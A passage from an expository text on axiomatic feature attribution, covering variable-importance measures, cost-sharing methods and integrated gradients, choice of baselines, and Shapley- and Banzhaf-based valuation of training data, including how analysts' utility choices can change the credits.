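The drawbacks are that the scores assume independent features and that the number of sets can grow exponentially. On one boosted-tree model, the scores took almost 500,000 times as long to compute as SHAP. On single decision trees they were much faster than SHAP, but only because the software required SHAP's slow general-purpose version.

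### Axioms for variable importance

Statisticians often care less about a particular model than about which features help predict an outcome in the population. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare two measures of how much a feature helps. Both are based on a game in which a coalition's worth is how much its features reduce the average squared prediction error. One measure is the feature's Shapley value, and the other, LOCO ("leave out covariates"), is its leave-one-out value.

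They see no reason to require efficiency, because importance needn't be additive when features interact. They also ask why an importance measure should depend on every coalition, when most coalitions give poor models that nobody would use. Finally, they find Shapley values harder to interpret than LOCO, which is the increase in error from dropping a feature, and ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

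Their main concern is correlation, which distorts both measures. Suppose there are ten features with a variance of 1, and the outcome is three times the first feature plus noise. If the features are independent, both measures give the first feature an importance of 9. If all ten are identical, LOCO gives it 0, because the others can replace it, and the Shapley value gives it 0.9. Now suppose the outcome is the sum of the other nine features plus noise. With identical features, the Shapley value gives the first feature 8.1, although it doesn't appear in the formula at all. (Verdinelli and Wasserman print a larger figure for this case, but symmetry and efficiency require an equal tenth of the explained variance, which is 81.)

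They propose three axioms instead. A feature should have zero importance exactly when the best predictor doesn't depend on it. Its importance should not depend on its correlation with the other features. In a linear model, its importance should be its squared coefficient. Decorrelated LOCO, from Verdinelli and Wasserman's *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), satisfies all three. It is the rescaled value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the others.

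Like the marginal game, it depends on the predictor's output for combinations of features that hardly ever occur. In a simulation where one feature was roughly three times the square of another, the estimate was much too small. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain". They recommend ordinary LOCO divided by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. This recovers the squared coefficient in a linear model, but in general it violates their own axiom about correlation. They treat the axioms as aims to weigh against estimation error, which is reasonable, but then the axioms don't justify the measure they recommend.

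*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) questions whether that axiom is right. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each adds should discount both for the overlap, but someone who wants any useful predictor may not. The paper proposes a single minimal axiom, that a feature has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other features.

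The standard Shapley value fails this test. If the outcome depends only on the first of two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, the second feature gets a share $\rho^2/2$ of the explained variance. At a correlation of 0.6, that is 18% for a feature that adds nothing. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) uses a similar example and also considers the result undesirable. An auditor looking for proxies might welcome it, but it is a false discovery for a scientist searching for the features that matter.

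LOCO satisfies the minimal axiom, as do decorrelated LOCO and several measures that shuffle a feature's values. The axiom therefore doesn't single out one measure, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues let the choice depend on the user's purpose. Their axiom also connects attribution to statistical testing, which has established methods for testing whether a feature adds information and for limiting the rate of false discoveries. In *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), Du, Roeder and Wasserman instead measure importance after transforming the features into independent ones. Their method recovers the correct ranking in simulations with strongly correlated features, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues find that it credits irrelevant features and produces many false discoveries.

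The minimal axiom makes sense only if no feature is an exact function of the others. In the fraud model with a duplicated warning sign, each copy adds nothing once we know the other, so both get zero even though the model needs one of them. We therefore have to remove the duplicate before measuring attribution.

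## Continuous inputs: cost-sharing axioms and integrated gradients

The present-or-absent game doesn't fit continuous inputs well, such as the brightness of a pixel or the embedding (a list of numbers) that represents a word in a language model. If the baseline is a black image, the baseline game evaluates the model only on images in which each pixel is either black or at its actual brightness, so the credits don't depend on how the model responds to intermediate brightnesses. A better fit is the problem of dividing a joint cost among users who demand different amounts, which Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, counts among the central themes of cooperative game theory.

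### Sharing the cost of different demands

Suppose a large household uses 5 units of water from a shared supply and a small one uses 1. The total cost is the cube of the total demand, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and the bill is $6^3=216$. Unlike a taxi passenger, who is either in the taxi or not, a household can reduce its use gradually.

The Shapley–Shubik method treats each demand as all or nothing. A coalition's worth is the cost of supplying its members in full and everyone else with nothing, and each household is charged its Shapley value in this game. The large household alone costs 125 and the small one alone costs 1. The large household adds 125 to the cost if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, so it is charged the average, 170. The small household adds 1 or 91, so it is charged 46.

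The Aumann–Shapley method, which Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, increases both households' water use from zero in proportion to their demands and charges for each small addition at the marginal cost at that point. When both households have received a fraction $t$ of their demands, total use is $6t$ and the marginal cost is $3(6t)^2=108t^2$. This averages 36 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, so each household pays 36 per unit and the charges are 180 and 36. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* notes that regulated and public monopolies can use such prices to divide joint production costs among their products, since the calculation needs only the costs and the quantities produced.

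*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) proposed a method that protects small users from the costs that large users cause. The small household pays 4, which is half the cost of supplying two households like itself. The large household pays the same 4 plus the remaining 208.

| Method | Charge for 5 units | Charge for 1 unit | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 180 | 36 | 36 and 36 |
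| Shapley–Shubik | 170 | 46 | 34 and 46 |
| Serial | 212 | 4 | 42.40 and 4 |

### From costs to models

To turn a cost-sharing method into an attribution measure, we replace the cost with the model's output, the demands with the values of the input, and zero demand with the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method then becomes baseline Shapley. The Aumann–Shapley method becomes integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, let $z(t)=x'+t(x-x')$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The credit of feature $i$ is

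$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\partial_i f\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The partial derivative $\partial_i f$ is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ alone changes. The integral averages this rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's total change. The credits add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of the feature's rate times its change in that step.

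Averaging the gradient along the line solves a problem with a simpler measure, which multiplies each feature's value by the gradient at the input. For example, suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the simpler measure gives the feature no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1.

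Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means two networks with the same output on every input must get the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfy this because equal functions have equal gradients. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit back through a network one layer at a time, don't. Their rules replace gradients with differences between the input and the baseline. The chain rule doesn't hold for these differences, so the attributions can depend on how the layers compute the function.

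The method also takes little computation, since 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum of the credits to within 5% of the right total. By comparison, baseline Shapley needs 10,000 model evaluations for a single order of the features in a 100-by-100-pixel image. However, integrated gradients need a model with useful gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule got identical credits despite being bonded to different atoms. This led them to discover that a flaw in the architecture made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. The discovery supports the method independently of any uniqueness theorem.

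### Why the path is a straight line

Baseline Shapley moves the features from the baseline to the input one at a time. With two features, it averages over the two routes along the edges of a rectangle, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how applying the Shapley value to smaller and smaller changes in the features approaches integrated gradients.

We can cut each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a player. If $f$ is smooth, the Shapley credits approach the integrated gradients as $m$ grows. A random order of the steps traces a staircase from the baseline to the input. With $m=1$, the only staircases are the two routes along the edges. With many steps, a random order mixes the features evenly, so when half of all the steps are done, about half of each feature's steps are done too, and the staircase stays close to the diagonal.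 Each small step changes the output by about the gradient times the length of the step, and adding up the changes from feature $i$'s steps gives the integral in the formula.

The water example illustrates this if we treat it as a model $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). With $m$ steps per feature, the credits are $180-10/m$ for $x_1$ and $36+10/m$ for $x_2$. One step gives 170 and 46, two steps give 175 and 41, and ten steps give 179 and 37.

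The two measures differ much more for the model $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with the same baseline and input. The output rises from 0 to 1. Neither feature can raise it alone, so baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5. On the straight line, whose points are $(5t,t)$, the second feature is always the smaller one and alone determines the output. Integrated gradients therefore give credits of 0 and 1. With two steps per feature, the credits are 1/3 and 2/3. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for baseline Shapley in this example, which doesn't follow from the definition.)

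Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Suppose the features are stocks of two ingredients that a recipe uses in equal amounts. Integrated gradients suit a cook deciding what to buy, since only the second ingredient is in short supply. Baseline Shapley is more useful to a cook who wants to know which ingredients are essential, because removing either one leaves nothing to cook.

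### The axioms that separate the methods

Both measures satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom. So do the measures with any number of steps in between, which means the four classical axioms allow infinitely many measures when inputs are continuous. Symmetry is weaker here than in the taxi example. It requires equal credit for two features only if the model treats them interchangeably and they have equal input values and equal baseline values, so it doesn't apply to inputs of 5 and 1.

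Economists had already found which further axioms would decide the matter. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (1995; journal version 1999), Friedman and Moulin considered cost-sharing methods that satisfy additivity and the null-player axiom. Three of their further axioms matter most for models. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity are the cost-sharing forms of the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi added for baseline Shapley. Proportionality, which Friedman and Moulin call average cost pricing, requires everyone to pay the same price per unit when the cost depends only on the sum of the demands.

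Scale invariance and proportionality single out the Aumann–Shapley method. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity narrow the choice to methods that average over orders of arrival, and adding symmetry selects Shapley–Shubik. Serial cost sharing follows from demand monotonicity and a cap on what a user of interchangeable goods can pay. It violates scale invariance because it depends on which demand is smaller. This makes it a poor candidate for models, since inputs such as temperature and income can't be compared in size.

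Friedman and Moulin also prove that no method satisfies additivity, the null-player axiom, proportionality and demand monotonicity together. In the examples above, baseline Shapley violates proportionality because it gives 34 per unit to one feature and 46 to the other, and integrated gradients violate demand monotonicity in the model that takes the minimum. At the input (0.9, 1), the first feature is the smaller one and gets credit for the whole output of 0.9. Raising it to 5 increases the output to 1 but reduces its credit to 0.

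That drop happens suddenly, where the two features are equal. Moving the first feature from 0.99 to 1.01 transfers all the credit to the second. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that such jumps can occur in networks that use maximums or rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It also proves that the credits change gradually with the input if the model's gradient does. At an exact tie, integrated gradients may not exist. For the maximum of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient is undefined at every point on the line between them.

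Proportionality is appealing when the features are parts of one quantity. Suppose a lending model's score is the cube of an applicant's total savings, which she keeps in accounts of 5 and 1. The score doesn't depend on which account a dollar is in, but baseline Shapley gives the large account 170 and the small one 46, so a dollar in the small account gets more credit. If she splits the large account into five accounts of 1, all six accounts are interchangeable and each gets 36. The money from the large account now gets 180 instead of 170, whereas integrated gradients give it 180 both before and after the split.

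The Aumann–Shapley method is the only one that satisfies additivity and the null-player axiom and also ensures that nobody can lower their bill by splitting a demand among several names or merging it with somebody else's. The economist Yves Sprumont proved this in 2005 for demands in whole units, as Bahel and Trudeau (2013) describe in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*. For such demands, the method is the Shapley value of the game in which every unit is a player, so it makes no difference who owns which unit. This protection doesn't extend to a fraud model with duplicated warning signs, because the duplicates aren't parts that add up to the original.

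On its own, proportionality applies to few models, because few depend only on the sum of their inputs, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, concede that it looks more sensible for investments than for features. Combined with scale invariance, it also covers models that depend on a weighted sum, because rescaling the features turns any weighted sum into a plain one. A logistic regression, for instance, passes a weighted sum of the features through a curve to get a probability. If income accounts for three quarters of the change in the weighted sum between the baseline and the applicant, the two axioms require income to get three quarters of the credit. That seems right to most people who use such models, and baseline Shapley doesn't guarantee it.

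The same combination also roughly explains why the axioms determine the credits for models that aren't functions of a single weighted sum. Every polynomial is a sum of powers of weighted sums, so linearity extends the rule to all polynomials, and polynomials can approximate any smooth function.

### The uniqueness claim and its repair

The 2017 paper gave a different argument for integrated gradients. A path method works like integrated gradients but may follow some other route $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input. If $\dot\gamma_i(t)$ is the speed at which the route moves feature $i$, that feature's credit is

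$$\int_0^1\partial_i f\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\dot\gamma_i(t)\,dt.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only measures that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom, citing the economist Eric Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as baseline Shapley, satisfy all these axioms too.

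Neither claim holds as stated. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demands rise and that charges are never negative. Neither assumption suits a neural network, whose output can fall as a pixel gets brighter. Without these assumptions, the axioms allow paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

Their counterexample is the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). On the first leg the output stays at 0. On the second, $x_1$ raises it to 1 and gets a credit of 1. On the last, $x_2$ brings it back to 0 and gets −1. The credits sum to the correct total of zero, and the path method satisfies all four axioms. But the second feature gets a credit of −1 even though its value is the same in the input and the baseline, which no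 average of paths that move each feature in only one direction could produce. Their paper leaves open whether every measure that satisfies the axioms is an average of paths when the paths are allowed to double back.

Lundstrom and colleagues found a similar gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's later uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi write the model as the difference of two nondecreasing functions and treat the credits in each as cost shares, which are never negative. But the axioms they use for this step, linearity and affine scale invariance, don't guarantee that the credits are nonnegative. Their theorem for baseline Shapley relies on the same step, so the objection applies there too.

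The second claim from 2017 also failed, because symmetry restricts a path only when two features have equal baselines and equal inputs, as Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas noticed in 2021. A path method still satisfies symmetry if its path is straight in those cases and bends in all others.

To repair the first claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no feature may get negative credit. This excludes the path that doubles back. Combined with linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom, it leaves only the methods that average over paths that never reverse direction. The axiom closely resembles the monotonicity condition that Weber's theorem needed for orders of arrival. However, it also excludes paths that arise when a method credits neurons inside the network. While an image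 brightens steadily from black, a neuron may switch on and then off again, so the path through the neurons' values reverses. Lundstrom and colleagues use such a method themselves and conclude that these paths can be useful.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the second claim holds if affine scale invariance is added. This axiom lets us rescale every feature so that its baseline is 0 and its input is 1. All pairs of features then have equal baselines and equal inputs, so symmetry applies to all of them. If the path raised one feature ahead of another, the method would give them unequal credits for some symmetric model. For example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives the features of $x_1x_2$ credits of 0 and 1. Only the straight line keeps all the features equal along the way. But the theorem covers only methods that use a single path. Baseline Shapley satisfies both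 axioms and is excluded only because it averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify preferring a single path on the grounds that it takes less computation.

Their other characterizations don't assume a single path. One uses proportionality with linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Another replaces proportionality and scale invariance with the null-player axiom and symmetric monotonicity, a relative of the marginality condition in Young's theorem. Suppose that everywhere between the baseline and the input, one model's output rises at least as fast with feature $j$ as another model's does with feature $i$. Symmetric monotonicity then requires that $j$ get at least as much credit per unit of change as $i$. In the cube of the sum, the output always rises equally fast with both features, so they must get the same credit per unit, as under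 proportionality. Someone who rejects proportionality should therefore reject symmetric monotonicity too.

The remaining characterization starts with how a measure divides credit for products of powers. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), baseline Shapley splits the output equally. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101, because it accounts for 100 of the product's 101 factors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive, but it is less so if the question is what happens when a feature is absent, since setting either feature to zero removes the entire output. They show that integrated gradients are the only measure that divides products this way and whose credits for increasingly close approximations of a smooth model approach its credits for the model itself.

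This rule also explains the numbers in the water example. The cube of the sum expands into four terms, worth 125, 75, 15 and 1 at the input (5, 1). The 125 belongs to the first feature and the 1 to the second, so the measures differ only in how they divide the two middle terms, $3x_1^2x_2$ and $3x_1x_2^2$. Baseline Shapley splits each of these equally between the features. Integrated gradients give the first feature two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, which brings its total to 180 with the 125 included.

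Despite these theorems, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best. They think the less common axioms indicate the settings where integrated gradients are preferable, and that other settings may have axioms that rule out integrated gradients.

### Why no axiom chooses the baseline

For the households, zero demand is the natural baseline, because a household that uses no water costs nothing to supply. Images and sentences have no such obvious baseline, and the axioms can't provide one because each of them takes the baseline as given. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ for any baseline $x'$. Affine scale invariance converts the baseline to new units along with the input, whichever baseline was chosen. In the model that cubes the sum, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (5, 0) changes the integrated gradients from 180 and 36 to 0 and 91, and both sets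 of credits satisfy every axiom.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that the credits divide the output itself. The baseline should also contain no signal. A tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture of a microscope can give it a zero score for "elephant", but attributions from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. For images they suggest black, though they accept that random noise contains no signal either and prefer black partly because the resulting attributions show edges more cleanly. For text they use an embedding of all zeros. No word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words.

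With a black baseline, integrated gradients give black pixels no credit, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for them. A blackbird's black feathers therefore get no credit even if the model recognizes the bird by them. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, such as averaging the results from a black and a white baseline, or from many baselines drawn from the training images. Other researchers have tried blurred images and random noise as baselines.

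Averaging over baselines can shift the problem to other pixels. In a linear model where a pixel of brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 has weight $w$, a black baseline gives the pixel a credit of $wx$ and a white one gives it $w(x-1)$. The average is $w(x-\tfrac12)$, so black pixels now get credit but mid-grey ones don't. With baselines drawn from the training images, pixels of average brightness get no credit. This may suit someone asking why the model responded differently to this image than to a typical one, but it's still a choice about what to compare the image with.

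Lundstrom and colleagues state versions of the axioms for such averages. The credits must add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Two interchangeable features with equal values must get equal credit, but only when swapping the features would leave the distribution of baselines unchanged. Averaged integrated gradients satisfy both conditions for any distribution, so these axioms don't determine which distribution to use either.

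Some later methods change the path as well. One adapts the path to avoid regions where the gradients are noisy, and another starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Sarpong and Commey add that a suitable baseline depends on the kind of data, and give paraphrases for sentences and reference sequences for proteins as examples. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and propose that studies report the baseline and the path together with the credits.

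## Valuing training examples

Valuing training examples requires no baseline, because one can delete an e-mail from a spam filter's training data and train the filter again. The players are now the examples, and a coalition's worth is the performance of a model trained on that coalition alone, usually measured on separate test data. The difficulty lies instead in the training, because the game requires a worth for every subset of the data, including subsets of two or three e-mails that no engineer would train a filter on.

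### Data Shapley

In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) credit each example with its Shapley value in this game. They imagine a thousand patients whose records train a small neural network to diagnose heart disease, and ask how to compensate each patient. A record's credit depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other records, so a record that contributes a lot to a logistic regression may contribute little to a neural network.

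"Data Shapley: Equitable Valuation of Data for Machine Learning" requires an equitable measure to satisfy the null-player axiom, symmetry and additivity. It presents the first two as requirements of equity, with little further argument. It defends additivity on the grounds that performance is usually a sum over test cases, so a record's credit should be too. That argument covers accuracy and most loss functions. It doesn't cover the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, because F1 isn't a sum over test cases.

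Efficiency is missing from the list. Ghorbani and Zou state that their three conditions determine the credits up to a constant factor, and that the leave-one-out value fails the conditions. Neither statement is correct, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier with no training data is right 50% of the time. Examples A and B are identical, and training on either or both gives 70%. Example C alone gives 58%, and C with at least one of the copies gives 90%. The credits, in percentage points gained over guessing, are:

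| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 12 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Banzhaf | 13 | 13 | 17 | 43 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The leave-one-out value gives the copies nothing, which may seem unfair, but like every semivalue it satisfies all three conditions. Only efficiency, which requires the values to sum to 40, rules out the leave-one-out and Banzhaf values here. The uniqueness of the Data Shapley value therefore depends on efficiency, the one axiom that "Data Shapley" neither lists nor defends.

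Ghorbani and Zou's experiments also support the measure. They flipped some of the labels in three data sets, including 600 of 3,000 e-mails for a spam filter, and then inspected the examples from the lowest credit upwards. In all three, they found the wrong labels soonest by using Shapley values. Leave-one-out values did reasonably well in one and about as badly as random inspection in the other two. Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 British health centres as suppliers of patient records. Nottingham's credit for predicting colon cancer was clearly negative. Age is the strongest predictor in the whole population, but Nottingham's healthy and diagnosed patients were of similar age, which they suspect is the reason. They don't propose paying people exactly their Shapley values, since the credits ignore matters such as privacy.

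### Two reasons to give up efficiency

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that efficiency, the axiom that credits must add up to the total, isn't essential in machine learning. The total is a model's accuracy, not money, so nobody goes unpaid if the credits don't add up to it, and looking for bad labels requires only a ranking. Without efficiency, they can choose among the semivalues.

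Data Shapley gives every coalition size the same total weight. Kwon and Zou think this wastes information, because one more example hardly changes a model that already has plenty. With 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples differed clearly in what they added to small coalitions. In coalitions of more than about 150 examples, noise hid the difference. This noise comes from which other examples are in the coalition, so it would exist even if training were perfectly repeatable.

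Beta Shapley gives small coalitions more weight than Data Shapley does. On average, a coalition contains half of the other examples under Data Shapley but only 1/17 of them under the version called Beta(16,1), or about 100 and 12 respectively in a set of 200. Across fifteen data sets, Beta(16,1) averaged an F1 score of 0.458 at finding mislabelled examples, compared with 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. But Data Shapley did slightly better when the task was to remove the least valuable examples from the full set. The best weights depend on the task, and the remaining axioms don't determine which to use. Kwon and Zou prove that fixing the total of the credits in every game would determine the weights, but a user who doubts that the credits should add up to the accuracy is unlikely to have another total in mind.

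Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, consider a different kind of noise, which comes from training itself. Neural networks usually start from random settings and see their data in random order, so training twice on the same examples gives different accuracies. Wang and Jia valued 20 images, 5 of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. They compared the runs by rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs order the images identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.86 for the Banzhaf value.

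The difference comes from the weights. With 20 examples, the Shapley value puts a weight of 1/20 on what an example adds to the empty set and another 1/20 on what it adds to the set of all the others, so random variation in a single training run can change the example's credit substantially. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to all 524,288 coalitions of the other examples. Wang and Jia define a safety margin as the smallest change in the worths that could reverse the order of two examples whose contributions differ by a given amount at every coalition size. For 20 examples, the Shapley value's margin is about 13 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times that of leave-one-out. They prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

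A ranking can be stable and still be poor, as a ranking by alphabetical order would be. The margin also guards against the worst possible noise, which ordinary training may never produce. In Wang and Jia's own test on mislabelled data, the Banzhaf value was best on 6 of 13 data sets, while Data Shapley and a version of Beta Shapley were best on 3 each. The Banzhaf value also measures something different from Beta Shapley. In a set of 1,000 examples, about 95% of coalitions contain between 470 and 530 of the others, so the Banzhaf value is close to what an example adds to half the data. Kwon and Zou would put most of the weight on much smaller coalitions.

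Wang and Jia considered keeping the Shapley value and redefining a coalition's worth as its average accuracy over many training runs. This is cleaner in principle because the axioms then apply to a fixed game. They rejected it because it multiplies the amount of training, which is already the main obstacle to using any of these measures.

### Which axioms survive estimation

Nobody can train a model on every subset of a thousand records, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the credits from a random sample of orderings, retraining the model each time they add a record.

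Efficiency holds exactly in every complete order because the marginal contributions telescope. In the example where A and B are identical records, the order A, C, B gives credits of 20 to A, 20 to C and 0 to B. The order C, A, B gives 8 to C, 32 to A and 0 to B. If only these two orders are drawn, the average credits are 26 for A, 14 for C and 0 for B. These add up to 40, as efficiency requires, but A and B receive different credits despite being identical.

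Symmetry holds only for the exact values, or for the estimates averaged over all possible draws of orders. If payment follows the estimates from a single draw, owners of identical records can therefore be paid different amounts. Drawing more orders shrinks the gap between the estimates, and averaging the estimates of records known to be identical removes it without changing the total. The null-player axiom holds in each order if training is repeatable, because a record that never changes the performance always gets zero. Additivity holds if one uses the same orders for both performance measures.

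Truncation weakens these guarantees. Late in an order, each new record changes performance very little, so Ghorbani and Zou stop once performance is close enough to that of the full model and give every remaining record zero for that order. They set the tolerance by how much performance varies when they resample the test data. The credits can then miss the correct total, though by less than the tolerance. Truncation can also hide harmful data. Suppose the full model reaches 90%, but would reach 93% without its mislabelled records. An order that starts with good records reaches 90% and stops before adding the mislabelled ones, which then get zero instead of negative credit. Ghorbani and Zou nevertheless report that truncation greatly reduces computation without significant bias.

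Their faster method for neural networks avoids retraining by updating a single model with one record at a time and crediting each record with the resulting change in performance. The credits still add up to the total change, but the performance after training on a given set of records now depends on their order. A coalition of records therefore no longer has a single worth, so there is no fixed game for the axioms to apply to.

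Other estimators preserve different axioms. Wang and Jia estimate a Banzhaf value by drawing random coalitions and subtracting the average worth of those without the example from the average worth of those with it. Every trained model contributes to the estimate for every example, which greatly reduces the number of models needed. But the two averages come from different coalitions, so an example that has no effect will usually get a small nonzero value by chance.

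In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) group similar examples into clusters, divide the credit among the clusters, and then divide each cluster's share among smaller clusters until they reach single examples. This reduced the time needed by up to a factor of 100. They acknowledge that the credits may not add up exactly to the required total, and prove that the gap is no more than the sampling errors at each level plus an error from any final group that they split equally. However, their game adds a bonus to accuracy for data that separate the classes well, so the required total isn't the model's accuracy alone. The proof also compares the estimates with an exact version of their own method, not with ordinary Shapley values.

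### Three choices that change the credits

More computation can reduce sampling error but can't determine what the worths should be. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) examines three choices an analyst must make in defining the utility function, each with several defensible options.

One choice is how to treat tiny coalitions. Suppose a shop fits a standard linear regression with 100 features to 1,000 sales records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a method that works with less data, or assign so few records the same value as no records. Neither option affects the shop's model. A popular software package for data valuation ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the data.

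Another choice is whether to score a regression by its mean squared error or by the square root of that error. The two scores always agree about which of two models is better, so they lead to the same choice of model. But they disagree about how much better it is, and Shapley values depend on the size of each improvement. Suppose three examples, P, Q and R, produce models with these errors:

| Training data | Root error | Squared error |
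|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| P | 6 | 36 |
| Q | 7 | 49 |
| R | 8 | 64 |
| P and Q | 5 | 25 |
| P and R | 4 | 16 |
| Q and R | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If the utility is the fall in root error, P gets 30% of the credit and Q and R get 35% each. If it is the fall in squared error, P gets 35%, Q 34% and R 31%, so P goes from last place to first. Squaring gives more weight to improvements made while the error is large, which favours P because it is the best single example. The shares also depend on how we score tiny coalitions. If we keep the root error but treat a model trained on one example as untrained, P's share falls from 30% to 24% and R overtakes Q.

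The remaining choice is the cost of a false positive in a classifier. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit,

$$\text{true positive rate}-\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{false positive rate},$$

and vary $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The penalty on the false positive rate then goes from 1 to 1.5. For a medical test or a loan, people who know the field well could disagree by that much.

Diehl and Wilson tested these choices on five data sets, three for classification and two for regression, mostly about medical or social outcomes. They varied one choice at a time, scaled the Shapley values so that the average payout was 1, and recorded the difference between each data point's highest and lowest payout. On the credit data, changing only the treatment of coalitions smaller than a tenth of the data moved the median point's payout by about 5 and some points' payouts by 15. Differences can be this large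 because payouts can be negative.

The rankings also changed. Some points in every data set kept nearly the same rank, but the median point's rank could shift considerably. Under a rule that drops the lowest-ranked 10% of points, between 2% and 5% of all points switched between being kept and being dropped across all the data sets and choices, which is a lot for a rule that drops so few. The Banzhaf value was much steadier than the Shapley value when the treatment of tiny coalitions changed, because it gives them so little weight. It was about as unstable as the Shapley value under the other two choices.

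These figures are the extremes for each point separately. Under the Shapley value, the payouts add up to the same total, so no choice of utility could give everyone their best result at once. Diehl and Wilson also estimated the values by sampling, which can make the ranges look wider than they are. But each test changed only one choice by a modest amount, while an analyst makes many such choices together.

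### How a biased valuator could use the freedom

A valuator who wants to favour certain contributors can list several defensible utilities, calculate the credits under each and publish whichever set favours those contributors. Diehl and Wilson show that this takes little more work than an honest valuation. Most of the work is training models on different coalitions, and the valuator can then score the same models in many ways. To try different cut-offs for tiny coalitions, the valuator only needs to store the average results for each coalition size and recombine them.

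Linearity, an axiom meant to make credits fair and easy to calculate, makes it even easier for a biased valuator to find the penalty that most favours a group. Under net benefit, a group's credit is its credit for true positives minus the penalty times its credit for false positives. This credit is linear in the penalty, so the most favourable penalty is always at one end of the permitted range.

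Diehl and Wilson tried this on random groups containing a tenth of the data, and the payouts to whole groups also changed. They conclude that a valuator could favour a demographic group. Their experiment makes this plausible, but they didn't test real demographic groups.

Some of these changes do not affect leave-one-out rankings. The leave-one-out value uses only the full data set and the sets that lack one example, so the treatment of tiny coalitions does not affect it. Switching between squared and root error changes the values but not their order, because each example's rank depends only on how good the model is without it, and both scores rank models the same way. In the regression example, removing P, Q or R raises the root error by 1, 3 or 4 and the squared error by 3, 15 or 24, so R comes first and P last either way. The ranking can still change with the weight given to false positives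 or the choice of test data.

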